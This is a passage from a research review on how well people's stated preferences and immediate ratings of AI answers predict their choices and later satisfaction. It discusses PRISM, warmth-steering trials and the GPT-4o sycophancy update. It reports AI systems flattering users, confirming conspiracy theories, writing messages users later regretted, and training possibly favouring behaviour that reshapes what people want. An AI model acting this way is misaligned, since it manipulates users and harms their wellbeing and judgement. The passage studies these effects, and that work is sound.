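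But people who said an attribute mattered more to them did tend to give higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it. The researchers built the composites and profiles from the judgements of a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so nobody's own judgements counted towards their result. They also removed the part of each judgement that the judge's own priorities predicted, because someone who cares about safety may see more of it in every model.

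Differences in overall model quality don't explain this result. Models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others (average correlation 0.92). When Chen and colleagues removed this shared part, the average γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, similar to shuffling traits in the speed-dating data, the average was −0.06.

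So part of the gap between statements and ratings comes from poor measurement. Participants did not perceive answers with more phrases like "seek professional help" as safer, so someone who wanted safe answers had no reason to reward those phrases. Figures and capitalised words had almost no relation to perceived factuality. With such proxies, γ could be close to zero even if people knew exactly what they wanted.

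Why the profiles worked better is less clear. They may be closer to what people mean by an attribute, but they also average many people's judgements, so they contain less noise than a score for a single answer. The composites, which should fall between the two, predicted perceptions poorly, with correlations from 0.01 to 0.12. Participants also judged only their favourite answers, so a profile describes a model at its best. A better test would have independent raters judge every answer on every attribute.

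Even the profile result is small in practice. If one person's priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher than another's, a model that is one standard deviation stronger on that attribute gains less than one point more, out of 100, from the first person than from the second.

### Requests for shorter answers

Participants could also write comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these for requests about length and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. The more often someone had asked for shorter rather than longer answers in their other conversations, the less length raised their ratings. For a person who had asked for shorter answers in all of them, the estimated bonus for length would be about 6.2 points lower, enough to cancel the usual 5.6 points.

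The link remained when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations, though it was weaker (3.5 points). People's relative priorities for the seven attributes did not detectably improve predictions of how much they rewarded length.

The search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder found, so the percentages are too low. Oddly, comments on a conversation showed no link with the weight of length in it. This may be because people can give a long answer the top score and still complain that it was too long.

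### Predicting the next choice

Next, Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps predict which answers a person will prefer. They started with a pooled model, which correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of new answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
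| Add stated priorities, using model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add feature weights from the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

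A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. The more flexible pooled model got one more right in about every 90. Chen and colleagues tried twelve changes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so even the small gain from comments may be due to chance.

People still differ in how much they favor longer answers. Measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, length had an average weight of 0.23, and the weight varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else equal.

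Six conversations per person are too few to identify these people reliably. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight for length separately from two halves of their conversations, the estimates correlated at only 0.02. In simulations where people did differ by the estimated amount, the correlation was still only 0.04. Applying the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data to the simulated figure suggests that each half would need about 60 conversations, instead of three, for the correlation to reach 0.5. PRISM therefore shows that short histories are of little use for personalisation, but it doesn't show that long ones would be useful.

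### Do people misjudge when they want help?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, draw a much stronger conclusion about people's insight into their own preferences. They asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work to imagine being a project manager. Each person saw 15 pairs of email requests and chose which request in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The requests varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender, and whether the task was routine or new. Participants then ranked these four attributes by importance.

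On average, people ranked urgency first, but across the requests, urgency had about zero correlation with how often people wanted help. Effort had a correlation of 0.60. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion".

That description is too strong. On average, participants ranked effort second, not last, at 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. This is a very small difference among 50 people. The form also listed urgency first and effort second, which could have affected the answers.

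The evidence about urgency is weak as well. The study used only 16 requests, one for each combination of the four attributes, and each request is one data point in the correlations. With 16 data points, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. More comparisons between the same requests wouldn't narrow this interval much, because there would still be only 16 data points.

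The wording of the requests also makes urgency hard to separate from the amount of writing. The four urgent, low-effort requests are for an updated slide, a file and two quick confirmations, which give an AI little to draft. Two of the four non-urgent, low-effort requests are for a paragraph or a short summary. If people wanted more help with urgent writing in general, these differences could have hidden it.

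Urgency's share of the themes participants mentioned hardly changed, from about 20% when they made their choices to 23% when they looked back on them. Lai and colleagues point out that 66% of participants mentioned urgency when looking back, while it appeared in only 20% of the reasons they gave at the time, but the later answers covered nearly three times as many themes each.

The study also compared three simple rules for predicting which request people would choose.

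| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on stated ranking | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Based on behaviour | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The comparison gives the behavioural rule an advantage over the stated ranking. Lai and colleagues derived the rule's weights from all 750 comparisons and describe no separate test data, so the rule seems to have been fitted to the same choices it was meant to predict.

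Their machine-learning models provide a fairer comparison because the researchers tested them on data left out of training. Logistic regression, which also adds up weighted attributes, scored 58.0%, and a random forest scored 60.5%. Behavioural data therefore gave an advantage of 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points over the rule based on stated priorities, depending on the method. The gap in scores between the stated ranking and equal weights is only nine of the 750 comparisons.

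The study gives reasonable evidence that people want more help with replies that take more effort. It doesn't show that they are wrong about urgency, or that asking them about their priorities makes a system worse.

### The same people two years later

Predicting old ratings is an indirect test of personalisation. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Leqi and colleagues trained models on the PRISM data and invited the original participants back to try them. In 2025, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models about four topics, without knowing which model was which.

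All four were based on versions of Llama, a family of open-weight models. One was unmodified, and another had a description of the user in its instructions. The researchers trained a third with DPO on all participants' preference labels together. They trained the fourth on the same labels, and it also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which the system placed before that person's messages.

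| Model | Share of first choices after one answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled labels | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| User description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled labels produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The individual codes added 1.46 points out of 100, a small but statistically significant gain. When participants ranked the models after their conversations, the two trained models did not differ significantly in how often they came first. The pooled labels included the returning participants' own labels, which may have reduced the difference.

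Length again explains much of the trained models' advantage. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 262 for the one with a user description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57, so the trained models' 49 extra characters over the unmodified model would multiply those odds by about 1.25. The odds were 1.31 times the unmodified model's for the pooled model and 1.46 times for the individually trained model. Most of the pooled model's advantage could come from longer answers, but the individually trained model kept a significant advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

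The poor result for user descriptions is only weak evidence against telling an assistant what you want. Some descriptions contained only demographic information, while others added a summary of the person's wishes and past ratings. The models were small, the prompts were basic, and most of the penalty disappeared after the adjustment for length.

The researchers also showed participants their own 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This probably overstates how stable the preferences were. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often defended choices they had never made, so people may readily accept an old statement of their own. A stricter test would ask participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one. But even a stable statement may not predict which answers a person will reward.

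### How well a simulated user replaces a person

Because simulated users are cheaper than people, developers often test personalisation on them. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each participant's demographics, values and stated wishes, and had it rank the four models as that person. GPT-4o ranked the person's real conversations in one version and held its own conversations before ranking in the other.

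| Source of the ranking | Kendall's τ with the person's ranking | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.22 means that about 61% of the pairs were in the same order, compared with about 78% for people's own ratings.

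The 0.57 measures agreement between two judgements a person made in the same sitting, so agreement after a delay would probably be lower. The simulated users would still have fallen far short of that lower level. The simulated version that held its own conversations also ranked the first model in the list highest 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while participants' top choices were spread almost evenly across the four positions.

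The simulated users matched the population's average preference much better than they matched the preferences of the individuals they represented. In both versions of the simulation, the estimated appeal of the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with the human results, although the version with real conversations swapped the top two. A high correlation is easier to reach with only four models. Newer models may make better simulated users, but developers would have to show this with individual rankings, because a good match to the average is weak evidence of a good match to individuals.

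### Readers and short pieces of fiction

Individual taste should matter more in creative writing than in factual answers. For *LiteraryTaste* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 60 people about their reading habits, their favourite genres and how much they valued qualities such as a gripping plot or original style. Each person then read 100 pairs of short extracts, mostly by human authors and some by AI, and chose one from each pair.

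Readers agreed only slightly on which extract they preferred. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both extracts in a pair were equally popular and nobody was unsure, a kappa of 0.14 would mean that two readers agreed on about 57% of pairs. Readers did share some tastes, though, and only six of the 60 preferred the human extracts to the AI ones overall.

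The headline results seem to favour learning from each reader's choices. A language model trained on one reader's choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices. A model trained on the majority choice of three readers predicted 67.7% of majority choices. Models that used readers' stated preferences scored between about 50% and 63%.

However, the 75.8% is probably much too high. Chung and colleagues tested each reader's model on the same ten or so pairs after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best score. With ten pairs, a model that guessed at random in every round would have a best score of about 74% on average. A real model's guesses change less from round to round, so the inflation must be smaller, but we can't tell from the published figure by how much. The majority model was tested on about 200 pairs, so this problem affects it much less.

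Logistic regression models fitted to one reader's choices scored about 62% without picking the best round. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61% using only a reader's survey answers and demographics. So a person's choices may have a far smaller advantage over their statements than the headline figures suggest.

Individual readers' survey answers may have contributed little even to the 61%. Without any information about readers, the same model predicted majority choices about as well as the model trained on those choices, so it could already estimate what people generally like. Replacing each reader's answers with another reader's would show whether the reader's own answers helped.

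### How this compares with the dating evidence

For both partners and AI answers, shared tastes predict people's evaluations fairly well, and individuals' own stated preferences add little. In the 43-country study of partners, adding people's own ideals to the average ideals explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in evaluations. Adding stated priorities barely improved PRISM's pooled model. The result also depended on the method of measurement in both areas, and a real but small link appeared once researchers measured attributes as people perceived them.

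LiteraryTaste fits this pattern less well because its readers agreed so little with each other. But no reader judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from different tastes and how much from near-random choices between extracts that a reader liked equally.

The AI studies also tested whether people's past choices predict their preferences better than their statements do. That depends on how much data there is and how the developer uses it. A few conversations per person hardly improved predictions of which answer people would prefer, but training a separate code for each person on the same kind of data produced a model that people liked slightly more.

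People's stated preferences were most informative where people wanted different things, as with religiosity in a partner. Length may well be such a feature of AI answers, since most people rewarded longer answers but some asked for shorter ones. A developer could therefore learn more about a particular user by asking about length than by asking about helpfulness, which almost everyone rates as very important.

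## Do ratings given at once predict later satisfaction with an AI?

Neither PRISM nor LiteraryTaste measured whether people were still happy with their choices later. Ideally, researchers would ask people to rate an answer when it arrives and again once they know what came of it. Most have instead randomly assigned people to versions of an AI, followed them for days or weeks, and checked whether the version that scored best at first still scored best at the end and whether its users were better off.

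### Four weeks with a warmer AI

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested warmth. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

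The researchers changed the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They had trained the vector to make the model more "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and showed a friend's interest in the user. Adding the vector at half or full strength gave two warmer versions, and subtracting it gave two colder, more formal ones. The fifth version was the unmodified model. Each participant used one version throughout and rated it from 0 to 100 after every conversation.

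In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people finding the colder versions more engaging over time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of warm behaviour in the long term.

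The first ratings correctly predicted the direction of the advantage but not its size. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions, but we can't tell whether they would have.

The size of the gain in engagingness still matters to a developer, because the same steering also made the model more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear. In separate tests, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in the trial. A developer might accept some loss of honesty for an 11-point gain in engagingness, but would find it harder to justify for a 4-point gain.

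People liked the AI most when its warmth was at half strength, and less at full strength. A developer who saw warmer answers win early comparisons and kept training in that direction could easily make the AI warmer than people like.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can check their phone more and more often while enjoying it less. A developer who counts return visits is measuring wanting, and may mistake it for satisfaction.

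Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI. They measured wanting mainly by how strongly people agreed, at the end of each week, that they felt sad their conversations were over.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Warmer minus colder versions | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the gap |
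| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Users of the warmer versions came to enjoy them less but grew more attached to them. A single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, which suggests that repeated use was responsible. But sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so part of that increase may reflect the end of the study.

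Liking and wanting both increased for 45% of participants, while 23% came to want the AI more and like it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. About 68% of all participants wanted the AI more over time and 41% liked it less, so if the two trends were unrelated, we would expect 28% to show both. The actual figure is lower, which makes it less worrying. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person came to want the AI more and like it less.

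Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. Users of the warmer and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month.

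The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics. The emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but the people who had them ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who talked about politics. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that talking about politics helped a little and the emotional conversations did no harm. That comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

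### Feeling understood by a sycophantic AI

A user's rating of an AI can also stay high while something else in their life gets worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral, or challenged them. A control group used no AI for the study. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

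People rated the sycophantic AI as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. Of these ratings, only how understood people felt rose over the three weeks. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise can't have come from the AI getting to know them.

The table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one on outcomes beyond the conversations. Cohen's *d* is the difference in standard deviations.

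| Outcome | Result (7-point scales where given) | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood people felt by humans than by the AI | 0.13 against 0.56 points | 0.25 |
| How much more inclined people were to ask close friends and family than the AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | −0.03 |
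| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |

An effect of 0.20 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the user of the neutral AI would be more satisfied with their social life about 56% of the time. The comparison is between two groups of AI users, so on its own it doesn't show whether satisfaction fell in one group or rose in the other. The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome.

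Ibrahim and colleagues think people came to judge their friends and family against an AI that understood them without effort. In their statistical analysis, the narrower gap in feeling understood accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. They didn't randomise that gap, so something else may have changed both the gap and people's satisfaction. They tested one alternative explanation, that a sycophantic AI makes people blame the other person in a conflict, and found no sign of it after a single conversation.

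Letting users choose probably wouldn't solve the problem. In another of the team's studies, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which. Afterward, 54.6% said they would most want to continue talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People seem to have known what they were getting from the conversation, but their choices and ratings of the AI couldn't reveal an effect on how they felt about their friends.

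### When use changes what people want

Training on later satisfaction instead may also be unreliable, because an AI can change the preferences by which people judge it. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

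Most of this difference came from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to talk to a human again. Among those assigned to a stranger, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Based on the sizes of the groups, about 68% of those assigned to the AI had wanted one in the first place, so five minutes with it barely changed their preferences.

The experiment also shows that a rating can depend on what the rater wanted beforehand. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. An automated analysis found that the AI's replies were just as empathetic towards people who had wanted a human, so the difference in ratings probably came from how people experienced the replies.

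A longer study by Shi and colleagues, done with OpenAI, provides better evidence that AI use itself changes preferences. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the start and end, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
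|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group used ChatGPT just as often but hardly changed, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the shift. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the effect on choosing an AI remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Only people assigned to personal topics showed a significantly larger drop in choosing a human than the non-personal group. Many of the 2,539 people who enrolled were left out of the analysis because they didn't complete the surveys or didn't use the chatbot enough, and those who remained may have been the people who liked it most.

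In a companion paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that such shifts reinforce themselves. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how upset they are, gets a kind reply, and is more likely to confide in the AI next time. The researchers worry that people will then invest less in their relationships with each other. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because they asked people whom they would talk to and didn't measure whom they actually talked to.

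A five-day study at Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), provides similar evidence. Each day, 992 people discussed their relationships with one of three versions of an AI. In two of the three groups, people ended up less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The study had no group without AI, so repeatedly discussing relationship problems could also be the cause.

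This makes satisfaction harder to use as a target. Suppose 100 people talk to an assistant about their troubles for a month, and the number who would take a personal problem to an AI rises from 32 to 43, as in the OpenAI study. The assistant has given these people something they value if we judge by their preferences at the end of the month, but it has drawn some of them into a habit they didn't want if we judge by their preferences at the start. They may have learned that the AI is better than they thought, or grown used to an easy substitute for something better. Their ratings might not show which happened, because people could give the assistant 6 out of 7 in either case.

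The same difficulty arises with couples, where people lower their ideals to fit the partner they have. Unlike a partner, though, an AI can be trained on millions of ratings. If developers reward it for how satisfied people are after a month, training may favour whatever raises that score, including behaviour that changes what people want or makes the alternatives seem worse. Measuring outcomes outside the conversation, such as loneliness or satisfaction with friends, helps to detect this because the AI can't improve them just by being pleasant.

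### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described what can happen when immediate approval has too much influence on a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

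The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The explanation is plausible, though, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and PRISM-X also found that fine-tuning on preference labels amplified sycophancy.

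OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this mistake because it relied on users' immediate approval, as the new reward signal did, so any flaw in that evidence would affect both.

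OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

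The case shows that users can give a model good immediate ratings and its developer may still withdraw it within days. It is weaker evidence about users' later satisfaction, because OpenAI didn't report asking those who had liked the new version whether they still liked it later.

### Ratings before and after acting on advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but doing so didn't improve their well-being. A rating at the end of such a conversation comes before the person has acted on the advice or seen whether it helped.

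Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for signs of the difference in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, they studied three ways an AI might "disempower" someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for harm was rare, which Anthropic puts at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

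To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

| Type of distortion | Rating when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for it | Rating when the conversation contained signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
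| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

In the cases of distorted action, people had often sent a message the AI wrote for them, for example to a partner or relative, and then regretted it. Typical comments were "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The second column of the table covers a subset of the conversations in the first. The classifier picked out this subset partly because the user had expressed regret. Someone who sent the AI's message and was delighted with the result would not have counted as a case of distorted action, so low ratings in this group are almost guaranteed by the definition. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't show that people changed their minds after acting on the advice. The people who give ratings may also differ from other users. The study does show that users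 tend to approve of these conversations at the time and that some later regret what they did, but it can't show how common that regret is.

Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if people find out in the meantime that the advice was bad. Some users took drastic steps, such as ending relationships or preparing public announcements, because of conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Most of them kept believing the theories, and their ratings stayed high.

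A reward model doesn't necessarily favour the disempowering answers that users seem to prefer. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts, designed to tempt an AI into disempowering replies, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change the share that were disempowering, so the reward model did little to encourage or discourage them.

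### Which early ratings last

Some immediate ratings match later ones. In the four-week trial, users rated the warmer and colder versions equally helpful, and this didn't change over time. A developer who compared helpfulness ratings after the first session would have reached the same conclusion as one who waited a month. In the DeepMind study, ratings of how appropriate the AI's replies were stayed flat over the five days. Ratings of its usefulness and competence rose at about the same rate for all three versions, so the comparison between versions stayed the same.

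People's judgements of what an AI does for them may therefore last better than those of how enjoyable it is. The topic also matters. In the four-week trial, people who talked about their emotional lives found the AI less helpful over time than people who talked about politics did, by about 0.28 points a session. Negative ratings are often informative too, and OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a sign that something usually went wrong. When a user can check an answer on the spot, for instance by running code, the immediate rating already reflects the most important consequence.

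First ratings can also be too low, as they were for the colder versions in the four-week trial. In the DeepMind study, two versions were told to personalise their advice. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from them than from the ordinary version, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. By the fifth day, the gap had roughly halved for the version that used a questionnaire about the person. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people at first found it intrusive for an AI to seem to know them, and then got used to it.

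None of these experiments lasted longer than four weeks, and nearly all of their outcomes are self-reported. In one exception, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time. 44% did so, but the average rate was about the same for the warmer and colder versions, even though users of the warmer ones had reported more sadness. Steady ratings over a month also don't prove that the advice was good, because someone who follows an AI's advice about a career or a pension may not learn for years how it turned out.

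## Choosing how to ask: choices, instructions, comments or questions

Suppose a traveller in Melbourne tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with a twenty-hour layover. She meant the cheapest reasonable flight but didn't say so. The agent could have learned this from her past bookings, from her complaints about an earlier trip, or by asking how long a layover she would accept. Ellis and Huang (2026) use a similar example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce an experiment that compares past choices with written instructions.

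### Past choices against written instructions

The 267 participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. While they could still look at these choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Then they made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's earlier choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict the new choices. Participants' bonuses could depend on what either agent chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

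| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy lotteries | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question per person. An agent that knew nothing about a person was already right 65% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from what people have in common. Instructions added 6 percentage points and choices added 9.

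Two of the harder choices between lotteries predicted as well as a participant's written instructions did. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, so people mostly picked the same one and revealed little about their own tastes. A developer who can design the options should therefore include trade-offs on which people differ, as a good conjoint experiment does.

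Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, they worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's own and mentioned expected value far more often. This shows that written instructions can contain the information and that people leave some of it out. Developers can't use this method to learn about someone without past choices, because Claude wrote its instructions from those choices. The result also depends on the writer, since GPT-5.4's instructions worked no better than people's own.

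The test favoured past choices, because the new lotteries were mostly slight variations on the old ones. It didn't cover less familiar situations, such as a traveller's first trip with a baby, when one sentence from her could be a better guide to what she wants than her past bookings.

Choices had the largest advantage among people who departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so the theory implies the person should choose the same prize both times. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 percentage points and of choices by 2.6.

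An agent that learns from choices will copy these reversals, even if the person would call them mistakes after seeing both pairs side by side. The experiment can't show whether agents should copy them, because it measured how well the agents predicted later choices, not how satisfied people were with the results.

Participants also had to decide which agent should act for them. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the agent that did better. This is not significantly more than chance, but with about 195 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 63%, so people may have had some insight. The agents also disagreed on only about three questions per person, so which one did better probably depended partly on luck, which nobody could have predicted.

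A developer can give an agent both a person's choices and their instructions, but the agent then has to resolve any conflicts between them. When the two implied different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Developers should check which one their model follows, since users may assume that it will always follow an explicit instruction.

### Changing how raters answer

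Developers can also ask for the same kind of feedback but change how people give it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make raters' judgements fit the assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from them. Participants compared clips of a delivery vehicle in a simple game that deducted one point for each move and awarded one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge clips by partial return (the points earned during the clip) and others by regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

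| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train raters to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train raters in one game and test them in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

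Showing raters the numbers worked, but developers can't do this because they would already need to know the rewards they are trying to learn. Training raters is practical, but those who had learned to calculate regret did not apply it to a new game. They reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. Untrained raters also already judged mostly by regret, which left less room for training to change their judgments.

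The easiest change is to reword the question. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping people would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. This wording significantly shifted answers towards regret, which was not the standard the researchers had intended.

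These results are less certain than the p-values suggest, because the statistical tests treated every label as independent, although each rater supplied dozens. The benefit for training the AI was also uneven. In most conditions, rewards learned from the altered labels led to near-optimal driving more often, but training raters to use partial return made the learned rewards worse when the raters stayed in the same game.

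These methods may shape people's preferences as well as measure them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the methods change only how people turn their underlying values into answers. This is convincing for the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the same points and could check the learned rewards against them. It is less convincing for AI responses, because raters bring their own values and there is no list of correct points to check against. Training raters to apply an unfamiliar standard could change what they prefer, as giving reasons did in the poster experiment.

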